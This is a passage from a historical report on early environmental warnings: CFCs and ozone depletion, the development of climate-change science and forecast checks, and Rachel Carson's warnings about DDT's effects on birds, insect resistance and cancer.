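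By 1978 researchers had found CFCs and chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which showed that the reactions that destroy ozone were under way. But governments had banned a profitable product on the basis of calculations, before anyone had observed the ozone layer shrinking.

### Waiting for the ozone to fall

Ozone varies with the season, the weather and the eleven-year cycle of the Sun, so a loss of a percent or so is hard to detect. Researchers did not confirm a worldwide decline until 1988, using data from ground stations. They later used satellite data to estimate the loss at about 2% per decade between 1970 and 1991 over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere.

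Better instruments could have found the ozone loss much earlier. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, ran a model of the atmosphere sixteen times from 1950, with the same emissions but different starting weather. The average of the runs showed the effect of human emissions, and the differences between runs showed how much ozone varies naturally. In the upper stratosphere, the loss between 1950 and 1964 was about eleven times as large as the natural variation. With today's satellites, scientists could have detected this loss over the tropics by 1957. Instruments that recorded only the total ozone overhead would have missed it, because natural changes lower down were at least twice as big.

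Most of that early damage came from carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that companies used well before CFCs became common. It supplied about 69% of the chlorine that people had added to the stratosphere by 1950. So a precursor of the harm existed seventeen years before Molina and Rowland's paper, but nobody could measure it.

The two chemists overlooked a reaction with nitrogen compounds that ties up chlorine, and some of the published reaction rates they used were inaccurate. As a result, they predicted faster and longer-lasting ozone loss than occurred. They corrected these mistakes themselves as better measurements came in, but the official forecasts kept changing. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7%. Its estimate rose to 16% in 1979 and fell to between 2% and 4% by 1984. Anyone following the forecasts in 1984 had some reason to think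 that the danger had been overstated.

### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their station was collapsing every southern spring. At its worst this seasonal loss, soon known as the ozone hole, removes about half of the ozone overhead. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units, and 100 units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at the Earth's surface. The hole is the area with fewer than 220 units (Kovac 2026, *The hole in the ozone layer is healing*).

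No forecast had included anything like the ozone hole. It turned out to be caused by reactions between chlorine and solid particles in the stratosphere, which Molina and Rowland had deliberately left out in 1974 because almost nothing was known about them.

In winter a ring of strong wind, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica. The air gets so cold that thin clouds of ice and frozen nitric acid form in the stratosphere, which is normally too dry for clouds. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is held in two compounds that are harmless to ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On the surface of the cloud particles, these compounds react with each other and release chlorine gas (Cl₂), which builds up through the dark months. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone as Molina and Rowland had described.

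The second half of their cycle cannot do much at the pole, because it needs free oxygen atoms. Ultraviolet light makes those atoms, and the spring Sun is so low that the ozone along its long path through the air absorbs nearly all of the ultraviolet. Chlorine monoxide molecules react with each other instead:

2 ClO → ClOOCl → 2 Cl + O₂

Visible light is enough for the last part, which frees the chlorine to repeat the cycle. Because ultraviolet is scarce, sunlight also makes hardly any new ozone to replace what is lost.

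In 1985, chlorine from CFCs was one of several proposed explanations for the ozone hole. Some scientists thought changes in the wind were carrying ozone away, and others suspected the solar cycle. In September 1987 NASA flew a research aircraft into the hole, and its instruments showed chlorine monoxide rising steeply just where ozone fell.

### Why the satellite missed it

A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since 1978, so it had passed over the hole for several years before three British scientists found it from the ground. The satellite recorded the low values correctly, but the processing software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors because nobody had ever seen ozone that low. The staff also had no routine for spotting a pattern in so much data. NASA had kept the readings, and after the British paper came out, its scientists used them to map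 the hole in earlier years.

Farman's group had far less data than the satellite team and used an old-fashioned instrument, but it had measured ozone over the same place since the 1950s, so it could compare each spring with earlier ones. The satellite team judged its readings against what it believed possible, based partly on models that left out the clouds.

### Right by a partly different route

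The table sets the claims of 1974 against what researchers found later.

| Claim in 1974 | Later finding |
|---|---|
| CFCs last for decades and build up in the lower atmosphere | Correct |
| Ultraviolet light breaks them up in the stratosphere and frees chlorine | Correct |
| Chlorine destroys ozone around the world by reacting with free oxygen atoms | Correct, but the loss was slower than predicted |
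| None about clouds over the poles | Up to half the ozone over Antarctica disappears each spring |

The warning was vindicated by this report's definition, because measurements confirmed the harm and most of the mechanism. But the worst harm came from a process that the scientists who gave the warning had not modelled. A sceptic could say they were lucky, since without the polar clouds the loss would have been a few percent, and the treaty might have been weaker or later.

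That objection somewhat weakens their numbers, but it does much less to weaken their main claim that long-lived gases were carrying chlorine into the stratosphere, where it destroys ozone. The polar clouds made that destruction worse. They had also stated the omission openly in the 1974 paper, so readers could see that the estimate was incomplete.

A gap in a model can make its forecast too high or too low. The nitrogen reaction that Molina and Rowland had overlooked made the real ozone loss smaller than they forecast, while reactions on clouds made it much larger. In 1984 the best available estimate understated the loss.

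### The Montreal Protocol

The United Nations Environment Programme called for a treaty in 1981. Negotiations took years, partly because Japan and several western European countries had recently built CFC plants and opposed strong measures. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set up only a framework for research and later rules. Delegates signed it two months before Farman and his colleagues published.

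The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer countries longer. Governments agreed to this before scientists had confirmed a worldwide loss of ozone or settled the cause of the hole. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban, and every country has now joined the protocol.

Du Pont acted on its promise in March 1988. Early that month its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Then an international panel reported that ozone had fallen over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica, and within two weeks the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. Fourteen years had passed since Molina and Rowland's paper. By then Du Pont also expected to sell substitutes that were on the way.

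The case that the harm was averted is strong. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Measurements of the real atmosphere are consistent with the treaty having worked. According to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. Guan and colleagues found that ozone has been rising since about 2000 in the upper stratosphere, where the 1974 theory applies most directly, but has not yet shown a statistically significant recovery in the lower stratosphere.

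### The ozone layer in 2026

The hole still forms every year, and its size depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 it was small, averaging about 19 million square kilometres at the height of the season. The World Meteorological Organization ranks it as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). At the hole's worst point, Antarctica was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010.

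A year later the hole was a third larger. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) gives its average area as 25 million square kilometres, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The amount of chlorine in the stratosphere had barely changed, but the polar vortex had. It was weaker than usual in August 2025 and unusually large in 2026, which left a bigger area cold enough for the clouds to form. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. The change between the two years reflected the weather, so neither year alone shows whether the ozone layer is recovering.

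Scientists count the ozone layer as recovered when ozone returns to its 1980 level. The last full assessment for the treaty, in 2022, projected that this would happen by about 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica if countries kept to their current policies. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates. The full report of the 2026 assessment is due at the end of December, according to the project's home page, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

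An exemption in the treaty could push the dates back. Factories may still use ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. The negotiators allowed this because they assumed that only 0.5% of the material would leak and that its use would decline. Instead, feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical leak at 3.6% of production. If that continues, the paper projects that the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years late, with a range of six to eleven.

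Cheating has been a smaller problem so far. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, had been rising since 2012 and that the new gas was coming from eastern Asia, in clear breach of the treaty. They found it by measuring the air, as Lovelock had. Large parts of the world still have few stations that could detect such emissions. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed building more stations but could not agree on how to run them, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty.

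## Early warnings of global warming

Governments signed a treaty on CFCs thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, but the idea that burning coal and oil could warm the planet took about a century to become the scientific consensus. Most of the people who first worked on it wanted to explain the ice ages, not to warn anyone, and those who thought about future warming mostly welcomed it.

Sunlight passes easily through the air and heats the ground, which gives off infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide and a few other gases absorb some of this radiation and send part of it back down, which keeps the surface warm. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, credits two people with discovering that carbon dioxide does this. Eunice Foote, an American painter and amateur scientist, noticed in 1856 that a tube of the gas heated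 up in sunlight, and the physicist John Tyndall measured its absorption of infrared in 1859.

### Arrhenius and the ice ages

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that halving the carbon dioxide in the air would cool Europe by 4 or 5°C, enough for an ice age, and that doubling it would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. He reasoned that a little warming from carbon dioxide would let the air hold more water vapour, which would trap more heat.

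Arrhenius's colleague Arvid Högbom had worked out that factories were already adding carbon dioxide about as fast as volcanoes and other natural processes. At the 1896 rate, Arrhenius expected the carbon dioxide in the air to take about 3,000 years to double. By 1908 people were burning much more coal, so he shortened his estimate to a few centuries. Neither estimate worried him, since he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant in Sweden. The German chemist Walther Nernst even imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the planet.

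Arrhenius was a famous scientist, but other scientists soon decided he was wrong. In 1929 George Simpson, head of the British Meteorological Office, wrote that experts now generally accepted that changes in carbon dioxide could have "no appreciable effect on the climate", as Fleming recounts in *The Carbon Dioxide Theory of Climate Change*.

### Callendar's paper of 1938

Guy Callendar, the English engineer who revived the theory, was an expert on steam who studied the climate in his spare time. He had a certificate in mechanics and mathematics, according to Physics World, and had learned his physics in his father's laboratory. He was an outsider to meteorology by discipline, institution and credentials, but the Royal Meteorological Society published his paper in its journal.

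Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, estimated that burning fuel had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, and that three-quarters of it was still there. The amount still in the air was enough to raise the concentration by about 14 parts per million, or roughly 5%. His figures for the concentration, taken from measurements around 1900 and 1935, were very close to what scientists have since found in air trapped in ice. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, a commentary on the paper, point out that he somewhat underestimated emissions, which made the share left in the air look too large. The modern estimate of that share is about half.

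He then calculated how much more infrared radiation the extra gas would send down to the ground, and how much the ground would warm as a result. He got 0.003°C a year, or 2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. His calculation was in some ways cruder than Arrhenius's, because he left out the extra water vapour.

Finally, he compiled temperature records by hand from 147 weather stations around the world. They showed warming of about 0.005°C a year over the previous half-century, or about 0.25°C in total. He had calculated about 0.15°C, which left two-fifths of the warming for other causes. To check whether growing towns had warmed the thermometers, he also compared city stations with rural ones. He found no such effect, although his samples were small.

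Callendar's temperature record agrees well with modern data. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared it with a reconstruction that uses more than 2,000 stations by 1935. The yearly values had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is the maximum. An extended version that Callendar published in 1961 had a correlation of 0.92.

The meteorologists who discussed the paper were unconvinced. Simpson called the match between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence", according to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*. Others reasonably doubted the old measurements of carbon dioxide, because a nearby factory or even a flock of sheep could change a reading. One critic pointed out that Callendar had considered only radiation and ignored the heat that rising air carries upwards. Warmer air might also produce more clouds, which would reflect sunlight and cancel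 the warming. Callendar admitted that nobody could yet calculate such effects. Some suspected the warming was a natural fluctuation.

They were largely right about the fluctuation. Hawkins and Jones think the early warming had several causes, including the fading effect of late 19th-century volcanic eruptions, the Sun and human emissions. Archer and Pierrehumbert write that the human influence did not rise above natural variation until the 1970s. Callendar was right about the mechanism and the temperatures, but most of the warming he took as evidence had other causes.

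Callendar also thought that burning fossil fuel was "likely to prove beneficial to mankind in several ways", because farmers could grow crops further north and the glaciers would not return. He had found the effect but did not warn of any harm. He expected the benefits to come slowly because he assumed that emissions would stay constant. The World Economic Forum's *The Callendar effect* (2022) gives his forecast for the 21st century as 0.39°C, which is less than a third of the warming that has already happened.

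### Was the absorption already complete?

Most scientists were convinced by the objection that carbon dioxide in the air already absorbed all the infrared it could. The gas absorbs only certain wavelengths. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported that an assistant had sent infrared through a tube of carbon dioxide and then removed a third of the gas, which hardly changed the amount of infrared that got through. Water vapour, which is much more abundant, also seemed to absorb the same wavelengths. If all the infrared at those wavelengths was already being absorbed, adding more carbon dioxide would have no effect.

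But the Earth, unlike a tube of gas, loses its heat to space from high in the atmosphere. Air near the ground absorbs infrared and emits it again, and so does the air above it, until the radiation reaches a height where the air is thin enough for it to escape. Adding carbon dioxide raises that height to where the air is colder and so radiates less. The Earth then loses less heat than it receives, and warms until the two balance. This happens even if the air below already absorbs all the infrared it can.

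Arrhenius had given much of this argument in his reply to Ångström, but few scientists seem to have noticed it. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt, a physicist at the US Naval Research Laboratory, published a calculation that supported Arrhenius, but in a journal that few meteorologists read. Callendar then argued that the bands of the two gases did not fully overlap, which persuaded some people. As late as 1951, a standard reference work for meteorologists dismissed the theory.

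Better measurements, which the American military wanted for weapons, answered the objection. They showed that at the low pressures of the upper air, each absorption band is a cluster of narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the lines of carbon dioxide do not sit exactly on those of water vapour. The upper air also contains very little water vapour. In 1956 Gilbert Plass, a physicist who worked on weapons and studied climate on the side, used a computer to add up the effect line by line and layer by layer. He found that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the surface by 3 or 4°C. He called climate change "a serious problem to future generations", though he thought it was centuries away.

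The objection did contain some truth, since each extra ton of carbon dioxide has less effect than the one before. The modern formula for the extra heating, in watts per square metre, is

ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀)

where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. Every doubling therefore adds the same 3.7 watts. The rise from about 280 parts per million before industry to about 427 in 2025 has already produced about 60% of the heating that a full doubling would cause.

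### Would the oceans absorb the gas?

Most scientists assumed that the oceans would take up nearly all the surplus carbon dioxide before it could warm the planet, because seawater holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air. Callendar replied that only a thin surface layer touches the air, and that this layer would soon fill up, while the deep water would need thousands of years to reach the surface. But nobody knew how fast the water actually turned over.

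Living things contain a little carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays over thousands of years, so ancient coal and oil have none left. In 1955 the chemist Hans Suess found that newer wood contained a lower share of carbon-14 than older wood, which showed that carbon from fuel was building up in the air. He and Roger Revelle, an oceanographer at the Scripps Institution in California, then used the isotope to estimate that the ocean's surface absorbs a typical molecule of carbon dioxide from the air within about ten years. Other measurements suggested that the whole ocean turns over in several hundred years. At first sight, both figures supported the sceptics, who expected the ocean to absorb most of the carbon dioxide from fuel.

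Revelle realised that the chemistry of seawater limits how much carbon dioxide the ocean's surface can absorb. Dissolving carbon dioxide makes water more acidic, which drives some of the gas back out. As a result, if the amount in the air rises by 10%, the carbon dissolved in the surface water rises by only about 1%, even though molecules move quickly between the air and the water.

Revelle and Suess published this in 1957, but their paper was hard to follow. Callendar read it and still wrote the next year that he did not understand why the oceans were taking up so little carbon dioxide. Two meteorologists in Sweden, Bert Bolin and Erik Eriksson, explained the point clearly in 1959. Unlike Callendar and Revelle, they assumed that emissions would grow exponentially, and they forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would rise by about 25% by 2000.

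### From one engineer to a consensus

Scientists still had to show that carbon dioxide was increasing in the air. Readings from a network of 15 Scandinavian stations had differed by as much as a factor of two, and a leading authority called reliable estimates from such limited areas almost hopeless. Charles David Keeling thought that the variation came from poor methods and local pollution. Revelle and Suess hired him, and he measured the air in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, with a much more precise infrared instrument. By 1960, with two full years of Antarctic data, he reported that carbon dioxide was rising about as fast as expected if most emissions were staying in the air instead of dissolving in the oceans.

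In 1965 a panel of scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson included a 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide, co-written by Revelle, in a report about pollution. The appendix said that by 2000 the increase in carbon dioxide might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate. The idea had reached the White House 27 years after Callendar's paper, but most experts were still not alarmed. In 1970 the climatologist Helmut Landsberg thought the worst case was 2°C of warming over 400 years.

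In 1979 the US National Research Council asked a panel under Jule Charney, a pioneer of computer models of the weather, to review the evidence. The panel estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The foreword warned that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late".

| Year | Who | Position | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | View of the warming |
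|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | Eminent chemist | 5 to 6°C | Distant and welcome |
| 1938 | Callendar | Steam engineer | 2°C | Beneficial |
| 1956 | Plass | Weapons physicist | 3 to 4°C | A problem for later generations |
| 1979 | Charney's panel | Official expert panel | 1.5 to 4.5°C | A reason not to wait |

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain that the recent warming was not a natural variation. He was an insider, but he was ahead of his colleagues. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the science, first reported "a discernible human influence on global climate" in 1995, according to *The Callendar Effect*, the American Meteorological Society's review of a biography of Callendar.

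### The cooling scare

Some scientists worried about an ice age in the 1970s, and people who doubt warnings about the climate often say that scientists predicted one. Measurements published in 1963 showed that the world had been cooling since the 1940s. In 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in smoke and dust, which reflect sunlight, might be enough to trigger an ice age. *Newsweek* reported in 1975 that cooling could reduce harvests for the rest of the century. The popular book *The Cooling* warned that billions might die by 2050.

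Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008), in *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, searched journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 about climate change over the coming decades or century, and followed up references in the papers they found.

| Papers pointing to | Number | Citations up to 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neither, or unclear | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

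The count disproves the claim of a consensus on cooling, but it does not show a consensus on warming, because many of the 44 papers made no forecast. A paper counted as a warming paper even if it only calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, and as a cooling paper even if it only calculated the effect of dust. However, a 1977 survey of 24 leading climatologists found that they leaned towards slight warming.

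Critics soon found that Rasool and Schneider had overestimated the effect of dust and underestimated the effect of carbon dioxide, and Schneider himself published a correction in 1975. Other researchers showed that the cooling had mostly affected the northern hemisphere. By 1978 Hansen and colleagues had tested a model against the cooling that followed a 1963 volcanic eruption in Bali, and concluded that greenhouse gases now had the stronger effect.

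The people who feared an ice age could point to a measured trend, as Callendar could in 1938, but neither trend was a good guide to what would happen next. Callendar's forecast was better because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries and builds up, while smoke and dust from factories fall out of the air within weeks.

### Checking the forecasts

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 forecasts published between 1970 and 2001. They looked for every early paper that forecast both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide, and added the forecasts from the first three IPCC reports. They then compared each forecast with the temperatures measured from its publication until 2017, or until the forecast ended. They counted a forecast as consistent with what happened if the 95% margin of error for the difference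 between the forecast and measured rates of warming included zero.

Ten of the 17 passed. Four of the others predicted too much warming and three too little, including Rasool and Schneider's. A forecast can fail because the model is wrong, or because people emitted more or less than its authors assumed. So Hausfather and colleagues also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating. Fourteen of the 17 passed this test.

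The scenario that Hansen called the most plausible in 1988 predicted about 54% more warming than occurred. The heating it assumed rose 27% faster than the real heating, mainly because he expected more methane and halocarbons than there turned out to be. Halocarbons include CFCs, which the ozone treaty cut. After correcting for the excess heating, the model still warmed about a fifth too much (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error.

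The test was not very hard to pass when a forecast had wide margins, and some forecasts passed through luck. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made their forecasts too hot, and left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made them too cool. In 1972 J. S. Sawyer correctly forecast a rise of 0.6°C by 2000, a success that RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls "somewhat fortuitous". One of the four researchers who ran the test also worked at the NASA institute that Hansen had led. Still, forecasters in the early 1970s could not have fitted their forecasts to a warming trend, because the world seemed to be cooling then.

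### What Exxon's scientists expected

The oil company Exxon also employed climate scientists. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 published papers by company scientists. They found 16 forecasts made between 1977 and 2003 and tested them against temperatures up to 2019, using Hausfather and colleagues' method. On average the forecasts predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the academic and government models. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the test and on whether scenarios were counted separately. Company scientists also expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000, which was about right.

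Publicly, however, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate forecasts rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". Exxon funded doubt about the science, as the lead industry had, but its own researchers had made forecasts that contradicted its public statements.

Two of the three authors disclose that they have advised plaintiffs suing oil companies. Their numbers are easy to check against the documents, but the results are weak evidence that the science was independent, because Exxon's scientists built most of their models with academics and copied four of the 16 forecasts from outside work. The forecasts are better evidence of what the company knew. Its scientists published some of them, but their warnings to managers stayed in memos for decades.

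### Warming so far, and the claims about its effects

The World Meteorological Organization estimates that the average global temperature in 2025 was about 1.4°C above the average for 1850 to 1900. In 2024 it was about 1.55°C above, partly because of El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2.5 to 4°C, which is within the range that Charney's panel gave in 1979. The basic claim of the early warnings was correct, but nobody has averted the harm they warned about.

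Claims about the effects of warming have a more mixed record than claims about temperature. A popular book of 1975, *Hothouse Earth*, described both polar ice caps melting, which for Antarctica would take thousands of years. In 2009 the former US vice-president Al Gore, citing a researcher, gave a 75% chance that the Arctic Ocean could lose all its summer ice within five to seven years. Arctic ice has shrunk a great deal since the 1980s, but more than four million square kilometres remained at the annual low in September 2025.

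Other claims cannot yet be judged. An Exxon document from around 1980 mentioned "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". That year has not arrived, and the wording is vague enough that the claim would be hard to check even then. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double in about 50 years, and that the warming could start a rapid loss of ice in West Antarctica and raise the sea by five metres. Carbon dioxide is far from doubling because emissions grew more slowly than he assumed. But glaciers in West Antarctica are retreating, and scientists do not yet agree on how much of the ice sheet will be lost or whether the loss will take centuries or millennia.

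## Silent Spring and DDT

In her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson warned Americans about synthetic pesticides. She collected other people's evidence and explained it to the public, whereas Patterson, Rowland and Callendar all made their own measurements or calculations.

Carson wrote more about DDT than about any other pesticide. Chemists had known of the compound since 1873, but its use against insects began only after the Swiss chemist Paul Müller discovered in 1939 that it kills them. In the winter of 1943–44 the Allies treated 1.3 million people in Naples with DDT in three weeks and stopped an epidemic of typhus, which lice spread. After the war, farmers and town councils sprayed it widely. DDT stays active for months, and the speaker who presented Müller's Nobel Prize in 1948 treated this as an advantage. In *DDT*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection of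 case studies, Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues call the early instructions for using it "staggeringly indiscriminate".

Carson had a master's degree in zoology and worked as a biologist and editor at the US Fish and Wildlife Service until 1952, when her books about the sea began to earn her a living. In 1958 a friend in Massachusetts wrote to her about birds that had died after a plane sprayed DDT to kill mosquitoes. Carson spent the next four years reading research papers and writing to scientists, some of whom worked for the government and helped her privately. Distillations' *Loud and Clear* credits her with the first coherent account of what long-lived chemicals do to the environment.

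Rachel Carson was an outsider to toxicology, medicine and the study of insects, and to the companies and government departments that promoted pesticides. She had scientific training but no research post, and according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur classes her as a citizen rather than a research scientist. Many of the people who first saw the harm were amateurs. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Silent Spring* (2012) credits birdwatchers with alerting scientists to robins that dropped dead soon after spraying.

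Carson made several claims, and they turned out differently.

| Claim in 1962 | Later evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides build up in food chains and harm birds | Field surveys and feeding experiments confirmed it | Vindicated |
| Insects become resistant | Hundreds of species have | Vindicated |
| Pesticides cause cancer in people | For DDT, strong in animals and limited in humans | Unresolved |
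| Pesticides could silence the countryside | Some species collapsed and many did not | Mixed |

### Birds and eggshells

DDT dissolves in fat much better than in water, so animals store it instead of excreting it. A predator takes in the DDT stored in everything it eats. Carson's best example came from Clear Lake in California, where the authorities had used DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats. The water held at most 0.02 parts per million of DDD. The fat of dead grebes, which eat the lake's fish, held 1,600 parts per million, or 80,000 times as much.

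She also explained why robins died in towns that sprayed their elms. The leaves fell, earthworms ate them, and the robins ate the worms. Eleven large worms could carry a fatal dose, and a robin can eat that many in about eleven minutes.

Carson reported that eagles were also raising fewer young, but nobody yet knew why. Derek Ratcliffe, a British biologist, found the explanation while investigating why peregrine falcons had become scarce. In *Decrease in Eggshell Weight in Certain Birds of Prey*, Ratcliffe (1967) compared how often nests contained broken eggs before and after about 1950.

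| Species | Nests with broken eggs, earlier | Nests with broken eggs, later |
|---|---|---|
| Peregrine falcon | 3 of 109 (1904–50) | 47 of 168 (1951–66) |
| Golden eagle | 2 of 35 (1936–50) | 12 of 48 (1951–63) |
| Sparrowhawk | 1 of 24 (1943–50) | 8 of 27 (1951–60) |

Most of the broken eggs seemed to be the work of the parents, which tend to destroy eggs that are already damaged. Ratcliffe suspected thin shells and tested the idea on old eggs in museums and private collections. He could not break those eggs to measure them, so he used an index, which the blog Birds Outside My Window gives as

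index = weight of shell (mg) ÷ [length (mm) × breadth (mm)]

Dividing by the egg's dimensions corrects for bigger eggs having more shell, so a fall in the index means a thinner shell. Ratcliffe published fuller results in 1970, in *Changes attributable to pesticides in egg breakage frequency and eggshell thickness*. The index had fallen by 19.1% in peregrines, 17.2% in sparrowhawks and 9.9% in golden eagles. In peregrines and sparrowhawks the fall began in 1946–47, just as DDT came into general use in Britain. Eight other species, including the buzzard and the raven, showed no significant change, so the drop probably didn't come from how collectors stored or measured eggs. Shells had also thinned most in the most contaminated parts of Britain.

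In the United States, Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found the same thing in three birds of prey whose numbers had crashed. Their eggshells had thinned by at least 19%, starting in 1947. Hickey and Anderson also compared herring gull eggs from five states and found that those with more residue of DDT and similar chemicals had thinner shells.

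All this evidence was still correlational, and other things had changed after the war. Biologists at the Patuxent Wildlife Research Center in Maryland therefore fed captive ducks and kestrels DDT or DDE, the longer-lasting compound that DDT turns into, and gave other birds the same food without it. The treated birds laid eggs with thinner shells. Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey* recounts that the biologists then found even higher concentrations of these compounds in wild eggs than in the experimental ones.

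Later researchers worked out much of the mechanism. A shell is mostly calcium carbonate, which a gland deposits around the egg. According to Oxford University Press's *DDT as an Endocrine Disruptor*, hens with high levels of DDT have too little carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme they need to deposit calcium carbonate. DDE also reduces the gland's output of a hormone-like substance that helps move calcium into the shell.

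Thin eggshells were only part of the reason peregrine and sparrowhawk numbers crashed in Britain after 1955. Many adult birds also died, and Ratcliffe thought that poor breeding had contributed to the crash and then hindered recovery. Dieldrin, an insecticide more poisonous than DDT that farmers adopted in those years, most likely killed the adults, and Carson had warned about it too.

Sweden banned most uses of DDT around 1970. DDT concentrations in Baltic wildlife then fell, and the white-tailed eagle, which had been failing to breed, began to recover. Sweden banned PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, at about the same time, so the DDT ban may not account for the whole recovery. Even so, the evidence for Carson's claim about birds is as good as the evidence for Molina and Rowland's claim about ozone. In both cases, some of the worst damage came through a mechanism that the people who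 gave the warning had not known about.

### Resistance

A few insects in any large population carry genes that help them survive a poison. If spraying kills the rest, the survivors breed and the next generation is harder to kill. Swedish observers saw signs of this in houseflies by 1948, and the speech at Müller's Nobel ceremony mentioned it, though only as a reason to develop more insecticides. Carson instead argued that heavy spraying would defeat itself, partly because it also killed the predators that had kept pests in check. She wrote that resistance among mosquitoes was already threatening malaria programmes.

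By 2012 more than 450 species of insects and their relatives had become resistant to at least one pesticide. Carson was right about resistance, but entomologists had known about it for more than a decade when Silent Spring came out, so for them her warning was hardly early.

### The town without birds

*Silent Spring* opens with an imaginary American town where the birds have vanished, the livestock are dying, and children fall ill and die within hours. Carson told readers that each of these misfortunes had happened somewhere, but that no real town had suffered them all. Many readers still took the chapter as a forecast.

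*Silent Spring* failed as a forecast for the countryside in general. Peregrines stopped breeding in the eastern United States by the mid-1960s, but American robins stayed common, and Ratcliffe found some species unaffected. Governments restricted the worst chemicals before anyone could see how far the damage would have spread, which probably averted part of it. Bouwman and colleagues point out that more than 10% of the world's bird species are now threatened, but this only weakly supports Carson because they also blame habitat loss and climate change.

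### Cancer

Carson's evidence on cancer was weaker. She described experiments in which rats fed DDT developed liver tumours, and a doctor's reports of patients who developed leukaemia or lymphoma after using sprays. She also noted that cancer caused 15% of American deaths in 1958, compared with 4% in 1900. Much of that rise had nothing to do with pesticides, since fewer people were dying young of infections and many more were smoking.

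In 2015 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC (2015) judged the evidence sufficient in animals but limited in people, where studies had linked DDT to non-Hodgkin lymphoma and cancers of the liver and testicles. It found no overall link between breast cancer and DDT levels in women's blood or fat. IARC's categories rate the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer in some circumstances, not how many people will get cancer at ordinary doses.

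Most of the breast cancer studies used blood taken from women in middle age, often long after DDT had gone out of use, so they could not show how much the women had absorbed as girls. *DDT and Breast Cancer in Young Women* (Cohn, Wolff and colleagues, 2007) instead used blood that doctors in Oakland, California, had collected from new mothers between 1959 and 1967. It compared 129 women who developed breast cancer before 50 with 129 women born in the same years who had not. Among those born after 1931, who were under 14 when DDT came into wide use, the third with the most DDT in their blood had about five times the risk of the third with the least. The study found no such link among women born earlier.

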